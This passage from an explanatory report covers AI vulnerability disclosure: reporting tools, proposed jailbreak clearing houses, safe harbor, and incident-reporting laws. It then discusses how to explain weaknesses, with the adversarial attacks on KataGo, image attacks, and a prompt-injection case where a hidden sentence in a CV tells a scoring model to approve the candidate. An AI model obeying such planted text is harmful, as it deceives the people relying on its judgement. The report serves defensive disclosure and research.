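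The tool then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. It suggests recipients based on the systems the researcher named, and the researcher chooses which of them receive the report. The researcher can also download the report and send it manually. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default, so there is no central collection of unfixed weaknesses to steal.

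One place to report a weakness is CERT/CC, which acts as a go-between for researchers and companies on software vulnerabilities. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts review each report and, if it seems serious enough, arrange disclosure with the developers and other affected companies. Involving other companies matters because the person who found a problem in one model may never have tested the others. CERT/CC can also give the weakness a CVE number and publish a warning.

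There is little evidence of uptake so far. At launch, FLARE-AI was a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations, though others had committed to connecting their systems. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, which helped the team remove confusing terms. Those sessions tested the form, and Longpre and colleagues leave it to later research to determine whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. FLARE-AI also can't change a recipient's rules, so Google could still treat a jailbreak reported through it as outside its bounty.

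FLARE-AI's connections to other reporting systems will also need upkeep. CERT/CC announced in *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* that from 17 November 2026, anyone who wants CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to act on a report must use CISA's new portal. After that date, CISA may not act on a report that FLARE-AI sends only to CERT/CC's older system.

### A clearing house for jailbreaks

FLARE-AI passes reports on, but it doesn't judge them or make anyone respond. In 2025, a paper with 34 authors from AI research, security and law proposed a permanent organisation to do more of this work. According to Longpre and Appel's summary of the plan, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including companies that build apps on someone else's model. For sensitive flaws, it would also decide how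 long to wait before telling the public.

The clearing house that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would check who was submitting jailbreaks, grade the jailbreaks against a common standard, and tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help researchers publish and pay them from a fund that the developers provide. It would also publish how many jailbreaks people had found in each model, how serious they were and how long each fix took. Deployers could use those figures when choosing a model.

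Such an organisation would have to store working jailbreaks, or at least enough detail to reproduce them, so it would need much stronger security than FLARE-AI. Developers that disliked its grades might threaten to stop paying it, and it could do little about a company that refused to take part. The Frontier Model Forum already has an agreement under which members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, can share information about jailbreaks, but outsiders can't tell how much they use it.

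In July 2026, the US government launched a clearing house called Gold Eagle. According to the law firm Steptoe, it coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches, but the weakness behind a chatbot jailbreak usually can't be patched the way software can.

### Legal risk and safe harbor

Testing a model can break the developer's rules. To prove that a jailbreak works, a researcher has to make the model produce something that the usage policy forbids. The terms of service may also ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and Longpre and Appel warn that these bans can deter researchers if companies read them broadly. The company could sue the researcher or close their account, which might end a project that depends on it.

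A safe harbor is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. Anthropic promises not to take legal action against anyone who tries in good faith to find and disclose vulnerabilities under its policy. But the 2025 policy excludes adversarial testing of its models, and the 2026 bounty rules exclude jailbreaks, so the promise may not protect researchers who test the models themselves. Anthropic also decides alone who acted in good faith, and doesn't promise to leave researchers' accounts open. xAI's security terms, which ran until June 2026, offered even less reassurance. Researchers took part in its bounty at their own risk and could recover at most $200 from the company if something went wrong.

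In their 2025 paper, Longpre and Appel want developers to refrain from legal action unless they have evidence that a researcher broke the published rules for testing. Developers would have to identify a broken rule, so researchers wouldn't have to depend on being believed. The paper includes legal wording that developers can adopt.

But a company's promise doesn't bind a prosecutor or another company. In *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, Cohen and Sherrets describe two attempts to address this problem in the United States. HackerOne has supported an exemption from copyright restrictions for good-faith AI research, and has urged the Justice Department to extend its existing protection for good-faith security research to AI research.

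In July 2026, five agencies from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Japan published guidance on how to run a disclosure programme. It includes safe harbor wording, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. This should make it easier for companies to start a programme. But a company could copy the wording and still exclude jailbreaks from its programme, as Anthropic does from its bounty.

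Developers probably have little to gain from suing someone who reports a jailbreak privately. A university with lawyers may be willing to rely on that, but a student working alone may reasonably decide not to report the weakness, and then the developer never hears about it.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

The law can also discourage developers from documenting the reports they receive. Suppose someone jailbreaks a chatbot, which then helps them poison their neighbours, and the victims' families sue the developer for negligence. The families would have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. An eight-month-old email describing the jailbreak, with a reply from the safety team, would be strong evidence that the company knew of the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers might avoid documenting risks because "creating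 such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence".

This gives a developer a reason to leave reports unanswered, but doing so isn't very safe. A court might decide that the company should have read its email, and even an automated reply shows that the message arrived. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest this incentive as one possible explanation for silence. In the xAI case, an understaffed inbox would explain the silence equally well.

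Their evidence that developers worry about liability is that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill that would have limited developers' liability for mass harm. OpenAI retreated from that position after a public backlash. The episode shows that liability matters to the company, but not that the company ignores reports. In any case, an independent clearing house would weaken the incentive to ignore reports, because it would keep a dated record of what each developer had been told.

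### Evaluators inside the companies

A few organisations now have much better terms than independent researchers. In its October 2026 post *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

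OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The company agreed on a scope of work with each of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can suppress an unwelcome report outright. METR's terms at Anthropic look somewhat stronger because redactions must be narrow, whereas "confidential information" in OpenAI's terms could include most details of how a safeguard fails. However, OpenAI has extended publication rights to more organisations. Readers could better judge how the companies use their powers to redact and delay reports if evaluators marked every redaction and stated the length of any delay.

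These arrangements let selected evaluators publish findings that a bounty participant would have to keep secret, but they don't help people who discover a jailbreak on their own.

### What the law requires developers to report

The main laws on reporting AI problems are about incidents. They mostly leave out weaknesses that haven't hurt anyone.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
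|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days |

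SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The fourth, which can count before anyone is hurt, is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A jailbreak that has caused no harm normally wouldn't qualify, because it involves a person getting past the safeguards rather than a model deceiving its developer.

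New York's law uses the same term and sets a shorter deadline, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. The European Union defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system has directly or indirectly led to harm such as a death, serious property damage or a breach of fundamental rights. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. If a developer received a universal jailbreak and confirmed that it works, it would probably not have to tell an authority under any of these laws unless someone had used the jailbreak to cause harm.

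California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the state, but a working jailbreak alone doesn't count as an incident. The law's whistleblower protections cover employees, not outside researchers. FLARE-AI doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't prepare reports in the form regulators require.

SB 53 could still help indirectly. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. xAI (2025), for example, wrote its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* to comply with the law. If a developer promised in its framework to review every serious jailbreak report within, say, ten days, California could enforce that promise.

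## How should a weakness be explained so that people draw the right conclusion?

Readers can draw the wrong conclusion even from an accurate report. After the attack on the Go program KataGo, for example, people drew at least three different conclusions from the same games.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in "visits" per move. More visits make KataGo stronger, and a recent version needs only about 64 visits per move to play better than any human.

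In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat the Go program KataGo. This attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could submit any position to KataGo's network and receive the output, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network.

The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by tricking it into passing too early. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while passing could still change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. When they trained a new attacker against the protected version, it learned instead to lead KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99 percent, and often collapsed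 only one move before the capture.

The ring attack also worked without the added rule, as these results show:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, so that much search is impractical as an everyday defence. The last figure is also less certain than the others because it comes from only 50 games, and the true rate could be between about 58 and 84 percent.

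The attacker is bad at Go. Tony Wang, a researcher on the project and a novice player, beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another, according to the project's page *Human games*. His teammate Kellin Pelrine learned its strategy by studying its games. Without further help from a computer, Pelrine then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program then available on a popular Go server. He also won a game after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

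Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* fairly describes Pelrine, who was one level below the top amateur rank, as a "strong amateur". A headline that says only "amateur" may make readers picture a beginner.

The trick also worked on other Go programs. The attacking program won only 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, while Pelrine, using the same trick, won six of nine games against Leela Zero. Someone who reads that the attack "transfers" to other programs can't tell which of these results to expect.

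### What the defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began playing 0.08 percent of its training games from positions in which the ring trick was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new version, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

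In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested newer versions of KataGo and two other defences. First, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. Second, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case KataGo's design caused the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defence. Some figures for the December 2023 version come from *Beyond the Board* (2024), FAR.AI's summary of the work.

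| Defended program | Attack | Search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
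| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so readers can't use the table to rank the defences. It does show that each defence reduced the danger. The separately trained attacker in the sixth and seventh rows was nearly useless once KataGo searched more deeply, and Tseng and colleagues found that successful attacks generally needed more compute to train than before. Yet every defended program still lost regularly to some new attacker, even though people can easily teach a novice to avoid the ring trick.

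In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explained why training against one ring of stones doesn't protect against the next. Rings differ in size, what they enclose, how firmly their stones connect and whether they are racing another group to survive. These features combine in an enormous number of ways, and hardly any of the resulting situations come up when KataGo plays against itself. An attacker finds one or two that work and stops looking, so training against those leaves many others.

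The gift attack has a different cause. Go forbids repeating an earlier position, but this rule almost never affects which move is best. KataGo's network apparently learned to ignore it in a pattern of stones where the rule occasionally decides the game, so KataGo gives away two stones and then can't legally capture one in return.

### "Obvious" or "just one bug"

When the researchers presented the first results online, one commenter predicted that most readers would say either that everybody knew neural networks had such weaknesses, or that the problem with rings was the only one and the developers could patch it. The commenter hoped readers would instead accept that any neural network may fail like this, and that nobody should build a safety-critical system that depends on it not failing.

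Another commenter soon had the second reaction, calling the result a "curiosity at best" because new training would almost certainly solve it. When pressed, the commenter said the remark applied only to the ring problem, not to weaknesses in general. Even that narrower forecast looks too optimistic, since new ring attacks still worked on the May 2024 version.

Before the project succeeded, Adam Gleave, one of the researchers, heard two opposing views of it. About half of the people who offered an opinion thought the team was extremely unlikely to find such a weakness, and about half thought it obviously existed and that there was no point in demonstrating it. Most people on both sides were very confident. Gleave was recalling these proportions from conversations, and regretted not having done even an informal survey.

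Gleave thought a weakness probably existed but was unsure how hard it would be to find. After the team blocked the passing trick, they considered cancelling the next attempt and kept it going only because they had spare computers. The attacker started winning a few days later. So the people who called the result obvious had reason to expect a weakness, but they couldn't have known how hard it would be to find or whether deep search would prevent it. Reporting only that a neural network has a weakness leaves out those new findings.

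### Would asking for predictions help?

The first commenter suggested asking people to commit to specific predictions before showing them such results. Someone might predict that larger models will solve the problem, or that a program as strong as AlphaZero has no such weakness.

Having readers write down a prediction should keep them from misremembering what they expected. Such hindsight bias may be why so many of Kelly and colleagues' participants, once they had heard about an attack, said they had suspected it. Researchers could also use the predictions to work out which experiment might change somebody's mind. If an audience already agrees that the weakness exists but expects a quick patch, the team should spend its time testing the patch.

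But the prediction has to be specific. "Will KataGo have weaknesses?" is too vague for any answer to be clearly wrong. A better question, asked in December 2022, would have been: "A year from now, will a newly trained attacker win more than half its games against the retrained KataGo at 4,096 visits?" Wang and colleagues' attacker won 47 percent against the May 2023 version, so the optimists would have been narrowly right. Against the December 2023 version, a later attacker won 65 percent. Whoever sets the deadline and the threshold can decide who appears to have been right, so both sides should agree on them in advance.

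People who predict wrongly may still draw the wrong lesson. Someone who was sure KataGo was safe can treat the attack as the only exception, unless they also had to predict what would happen after a patch. Others may be so surprised that they conclude AI is useless. Most newspaper readers have no opinion about Go programs and won't stop to write one down.

Predictions are therefore better suited to small groups, such as a committee of legislators about to see a demonstration. The presenter could ask each member to write down how likely the attack is to work, and how likely a similar one is to work after the developer's fix. A presenter who gives the same briefing to several groups could easily test whether this helps by asking for predictions in a randomly chosen half of them, then asking everyone a month later what the demonstration showed.

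### An analogy that suggests the wrong fix

Explanations of a new weakness often compare it to a familiar one. In December 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the popular comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection was dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the agency, wrote that many security professionals with experience of web applications assumed the two attacks were alike. He was describing conversations rather than a survey, but many of the practitioners in earlier studies had also confused attacks on models with ordinary computer security.

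SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a library's website lets visitors search for books by title. The website inserts whatever the visitor types into an SQL command that finds the book. If the visitor types part of a command instead of a title, a badly built website inserts that too, and the database carries it out. Attackers have used this method, called SQL injection, to steal or alter entire databases.

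Prompt injection looks very similar. In David C's example, a recruiter uses an AI model to score CVs, and the recruiter's software combines the scoring instruction with the text of each CV. A candidate may get an interview by hiding a sentence in their CV that tells the model to approve them. In both cases, somebody supplies information and the system treats it as an instruction.

The comparison does not extend to the fix. Web developers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query. The website sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. The database never treats that text as a command, whatever the visitor types, so developers don't have to anticipate every trick.

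Current language models have no such gap. A model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. Developers can put labels around the CV or train the model to give more weight to the recruiter's instruction. These measures make attacks harder, but they don't give the model a separate channel for text that can't act as instructions. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

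A developer who believes prompt injection is like SQL injection will probably look for the equivalent of a parameterised query, and may buy a product that claims to provide one. David C advises being wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection, and of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. For a general audience, you could compare the model to a temporary worker who has keys to the building but can't reliably distinguish the manager's notes from forged ones. You would probably take away the keys this worker didn't need rather than try to train them to detect every forgery.

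Explaining the weakness this way leads to the right precautions. David C quotes a rule from an online discussion: when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to do anything you wouldn't let the stranger do. Other advice includes recording what the model reads and does, and watching for failed attempts to use connected programs, because an attacker will probably need several tries. If a company can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

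The comparison with SQL injection is still useful as a warning about delay, as long as the person making it adds that there may be no complete fix for prompt injection. Many websites remained open to SQL injection for years after its discovery in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, before better tools made them rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies now put language models into everything without planning for prompt injection.

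Even a warning about a misunderstanding can change as others repeat it. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* correctly explains why SQL injection has a better fix than prompt injection. But it calls the two attacks "conceptually similar" and reports that breaches would probably exceed those of the SQL era, while David C's post says only that a similar wave "may follow". It adds that most authorities think the only way to avoid prompt injection is to stop using language models. A reader could conclude that they must either give up AI or accept the danger, and miss the advice about limiting what the model can do.

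### Leaving out the attacker

Researchers can overstate a danger without getting any fact wrong if they leave out the threat model, meaning who would attack, with what access and skill, and why. Gilmer and colleagues criticized their own field for this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). Many papers justified studying tiny changes to images on security grounds, but few described an attacker who would need the changes to be tiny. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could cover it or take it down, and wouldn't need stickers that leave it looking almost normal.

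Wang and colleagues found a similar problem with another attack on KataGo. That attack made KataGo play badly by adding two stones to the board, so the game record included a poor move KataGo hadn't chosen. But an attacker who could force KataGo to make a particular move could simply make it resign. Wang and colleagues limited their own attacker to placing stones and passing during a game, like any other player.

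The same technique can be a serious threat in one setting and an unlikely one in another. Suppose a website uses a neural network to block violent pictures. Someone who wants to post one controls every pixel of the file and can try again after each refusal. The picture must still look the same to people, so the attacker needs small changes. A report about small changes should therefore mention upload filters, even if a stop sign makes a better illustration.

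Researchers also have good reasons to study attacks that nobody would carry out. Tiny changes to images can reveal what a network has learned, and Go is a convenient way to study whether very capable programs can still fail badly. One researcher who gives talks on adversarial examples said that experts usually know the difference between an unsolved research problem and a real threat, but journalists and policymakers often miss it. Another replied that many papers introduce a new kind of adversarial example without explaining which it is. One sentence in the paper and the press release would make this clear, such as "We don't expect anyone to attack a product this way, but the result shows that..."

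### Citing failures that are out of date

The opposite mistake is to understate what AI systems can do. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman criticised language researchers who cited the failures of old or weak models as if they applied to current ones. His main example was a 2017 study in which adding a distracting sentence made reading programs give wrong answers. Researchers were still citing it as evidence of a general limitation after much better models had replaced those programs. Bowman understood why people wanted to counter hype, but argued that understating progress would make researchers lose credibility and leave society less prepared for the effects of capable systems.

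The 97 percent figure for KataGo can mislead in the same way. It applies to a 2022 version using 4,096 visits, and the original attacker no longer worked against a version released the following year. Quoting the figure in the present tense is therefore wrong, even if newer attacks still beat later versions.

People also understate a system when they treat one weakness as a measure of its general ability. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* concluded from Pelrine's wins that AI players are "not as sophisticated as we were led to think". But KataGo would still easily beat almost anyone who didn't know the trick. The result is surprising because it shows that a program can be far better than any human at Go and still lose to a simple trap, and readers miss this if they decide that the program was never very good.

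A match in 2026 is similarly easy to misread. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reported on 21 July that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, had beaten KataGo two games to one. The Korean headline credits Shin with a move that surpassed AI, but doesn't mention that he had a two-stone handicap and more time to think. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that these terms were meant to give both sides a roughly equal chance. Shin's win is impressive, but it isn't evidence that people have caught up with KataGo.

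Confusing a system's ability with its resistance to attack can affect decisions about other systems. An official who decides that AI is overrated because it loses at Go may also dismiss a report that a model can find security bugs, while one who has heard only that AI is superhuman may let it approve payments without review.

### A checklist for reporting a weakness

Most of these mistakes happen when an explanation leaves out details that researchers already have. A paper, press release or briefing should cover the seven points in the table, which applies them to the ring attack.

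| Point | What to state | Example: the ring attack on KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | What the team tested, when, and with which settings | The strongest KataGo network of 2022, with 4,096 visits per move |
| Attacker's access | What the attacker must see, control or know | Could submit any position to the network and see its output, but made only legal moves during games |
| Success rate | How often it worked, out of how many attempts | 97.3 percent of 1,000 games |
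| Other tools | What the attacker could achieve without this method | Even the best human players couldn't expect to beat this version in a normal game |
| Single bug or class | Whether variations of the attack also work | A large class, since rings can take many forms |
| Fix status | What the developer has done, and whether anyone attacked the fix | Retraining stopped the original attacker, but new ones still beat the May 2024 version |
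| Who should act | Who can reduce the harm, and how | Developers of similar programs should test them with trained attackers. Hobby players needn't do anything. |

The success rate needs particular care because it can refer to a single attempt or to repeated attempts. An attack that works 1 percent of the time sounds harmless, but 250 independent attempts would give an attacker a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts may not be independent, though. If a model always refuses a certain wording, repeating it won't help. Researchers should therefore report the rate per attempt, how many attempts they made for each target, and whether they changed the attack between attempts.

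Comparing an attack with other means available to an attacker helps readers judge how much it matters. This comparison was central to the dispute over Claude Fable 5. The right comparison depends on the attack. Researchers might compare a jailbreak with using a search engine or a rival model, and an attack on stop-sign recognition with painting over the sign.

"Fixed" can also mean that the developer has blocked the exact example in the report, similar examples, or new attacks designed to get past the fix. KataGo's first round of retraining worked against the original attacker but failed against a retrained one. If only the reported attack has been tested, a careful researcher would write "the reported attack no longer works, and nobody has yet tested variations."

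A researcher can cover all seven points without revealing the method. For example, they can say that an attack needs only an email to the victim and works one time in five, but leave out what the email says. If the developer has asked for secrecy about one of the points, the researcher can say so in the report.

### One news story for three audiences

Neuroscience News' *AI Vulnerabilities Exposed* (2023) is a good candidate for rewriting. The article uses a press text from North Carolina State University, and its headline calls adversarial attacks "more common and dangerous than expected". It describes QuadAttacK, a program that analyzes how a network makes decisions and then alters pictures to change those decisions. The researchers tried it on four widely used image-recognition networks and found all four very vulnerable.

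Four networks are too few to show how common a weakness is across AI in general. Ten years earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had found adversarial examples for every network they studied, so it shouldn't have been much of a surprise that all four were vulnerable. The researchers' precise control over the mistakes was newer. As the title of their paper indicates, they could choose the order of a network's top several guesses.

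The article also mentions a stop sign with stickers and a hacked X-ray machine as examples of what somebody might do, but it describes no test on a car or a medical device. It gives no success rate and doesn't specify what access an attacker would need. Tianfu Wu, one of the researchers, says that you don't want to put a system into practical use if it can't withstand such attacks. That is too sweeping, because a company can often protect a vulnerable network by controlling who supplies the pictures or having a person check the result.

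A version for users could be short:

> Researchers have built a program that alters pictures to make image-recognition AI give wrong answers. In 2023, they tried it on four widely used networks, and all four were easy to fool. They didn't test self-driving cars or medical scanners, and they didn't report any real attacks. You don't need to change anything because of this study. But image-recognition apps also make mistakes on unaltered pictures, so they aren't a reliable way to tell whether a wild mushroom is safe to eat.

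Deployers need to work out whether the study applies to their own product:

> If you use AI to recognise images, your risk depends partly on whether strangers can supply or alter the pictures, and whether they would gain from a wrong answer. An insurer that accepts photos of damaged cars has more reason to worry than a factory that photographs its own parts. In 2023, researchers fooled four common networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ViT-B and DeiT-S. Their announcement doesn't include the attack's success rate or the access it required, so it's worth asking your supplier to test your system. The researchers have released their program for this purpose. They hadn't yet published a fix, and blocking one altered picture won't stop others. A person should check any decision where a mistake would be serious.

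Legislators need to know how strong the evidence is and what they could ask for:

> Researchers have known since 2013 that small changes to a picture can fool image-recognition AI. A 2023 study of four networks found that an attacker can also control which wrong answer the AI gives. The study doesn't show how many products are at risk or that anyone has caused an accident this way, so it isn't a reason to withdraw a particular product. Where a wrong answer could injure someone, it is worth asking the manufacturer who could tamper with the pictures, whether independent testers have tried to fool the complete product, and what happens if someone succeeds. A manufacturer that has tested only the network, and only on ordinary pictures, can't answer these questions.

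These versions are too long for a headline, and some editors will want something more exciting. An accurate headline could still be interesting: "Altered pictures can make AI see whatever an attacker chooses, lab tests find." This includes what was new and where it happened, but leaves out the number of networks.

A press office could test the rewritten versions before using them by showing the original article to 200 people and the new version for users to another 200, chosen at random. Both groups would answer multiple-choice questions about what the researchers had tested and what readers should do about it. Some of the wrong answers should overstate the danger and others should understate it. With groups of this size, a difference of more than about ten percentage points would probably not be due to chance.
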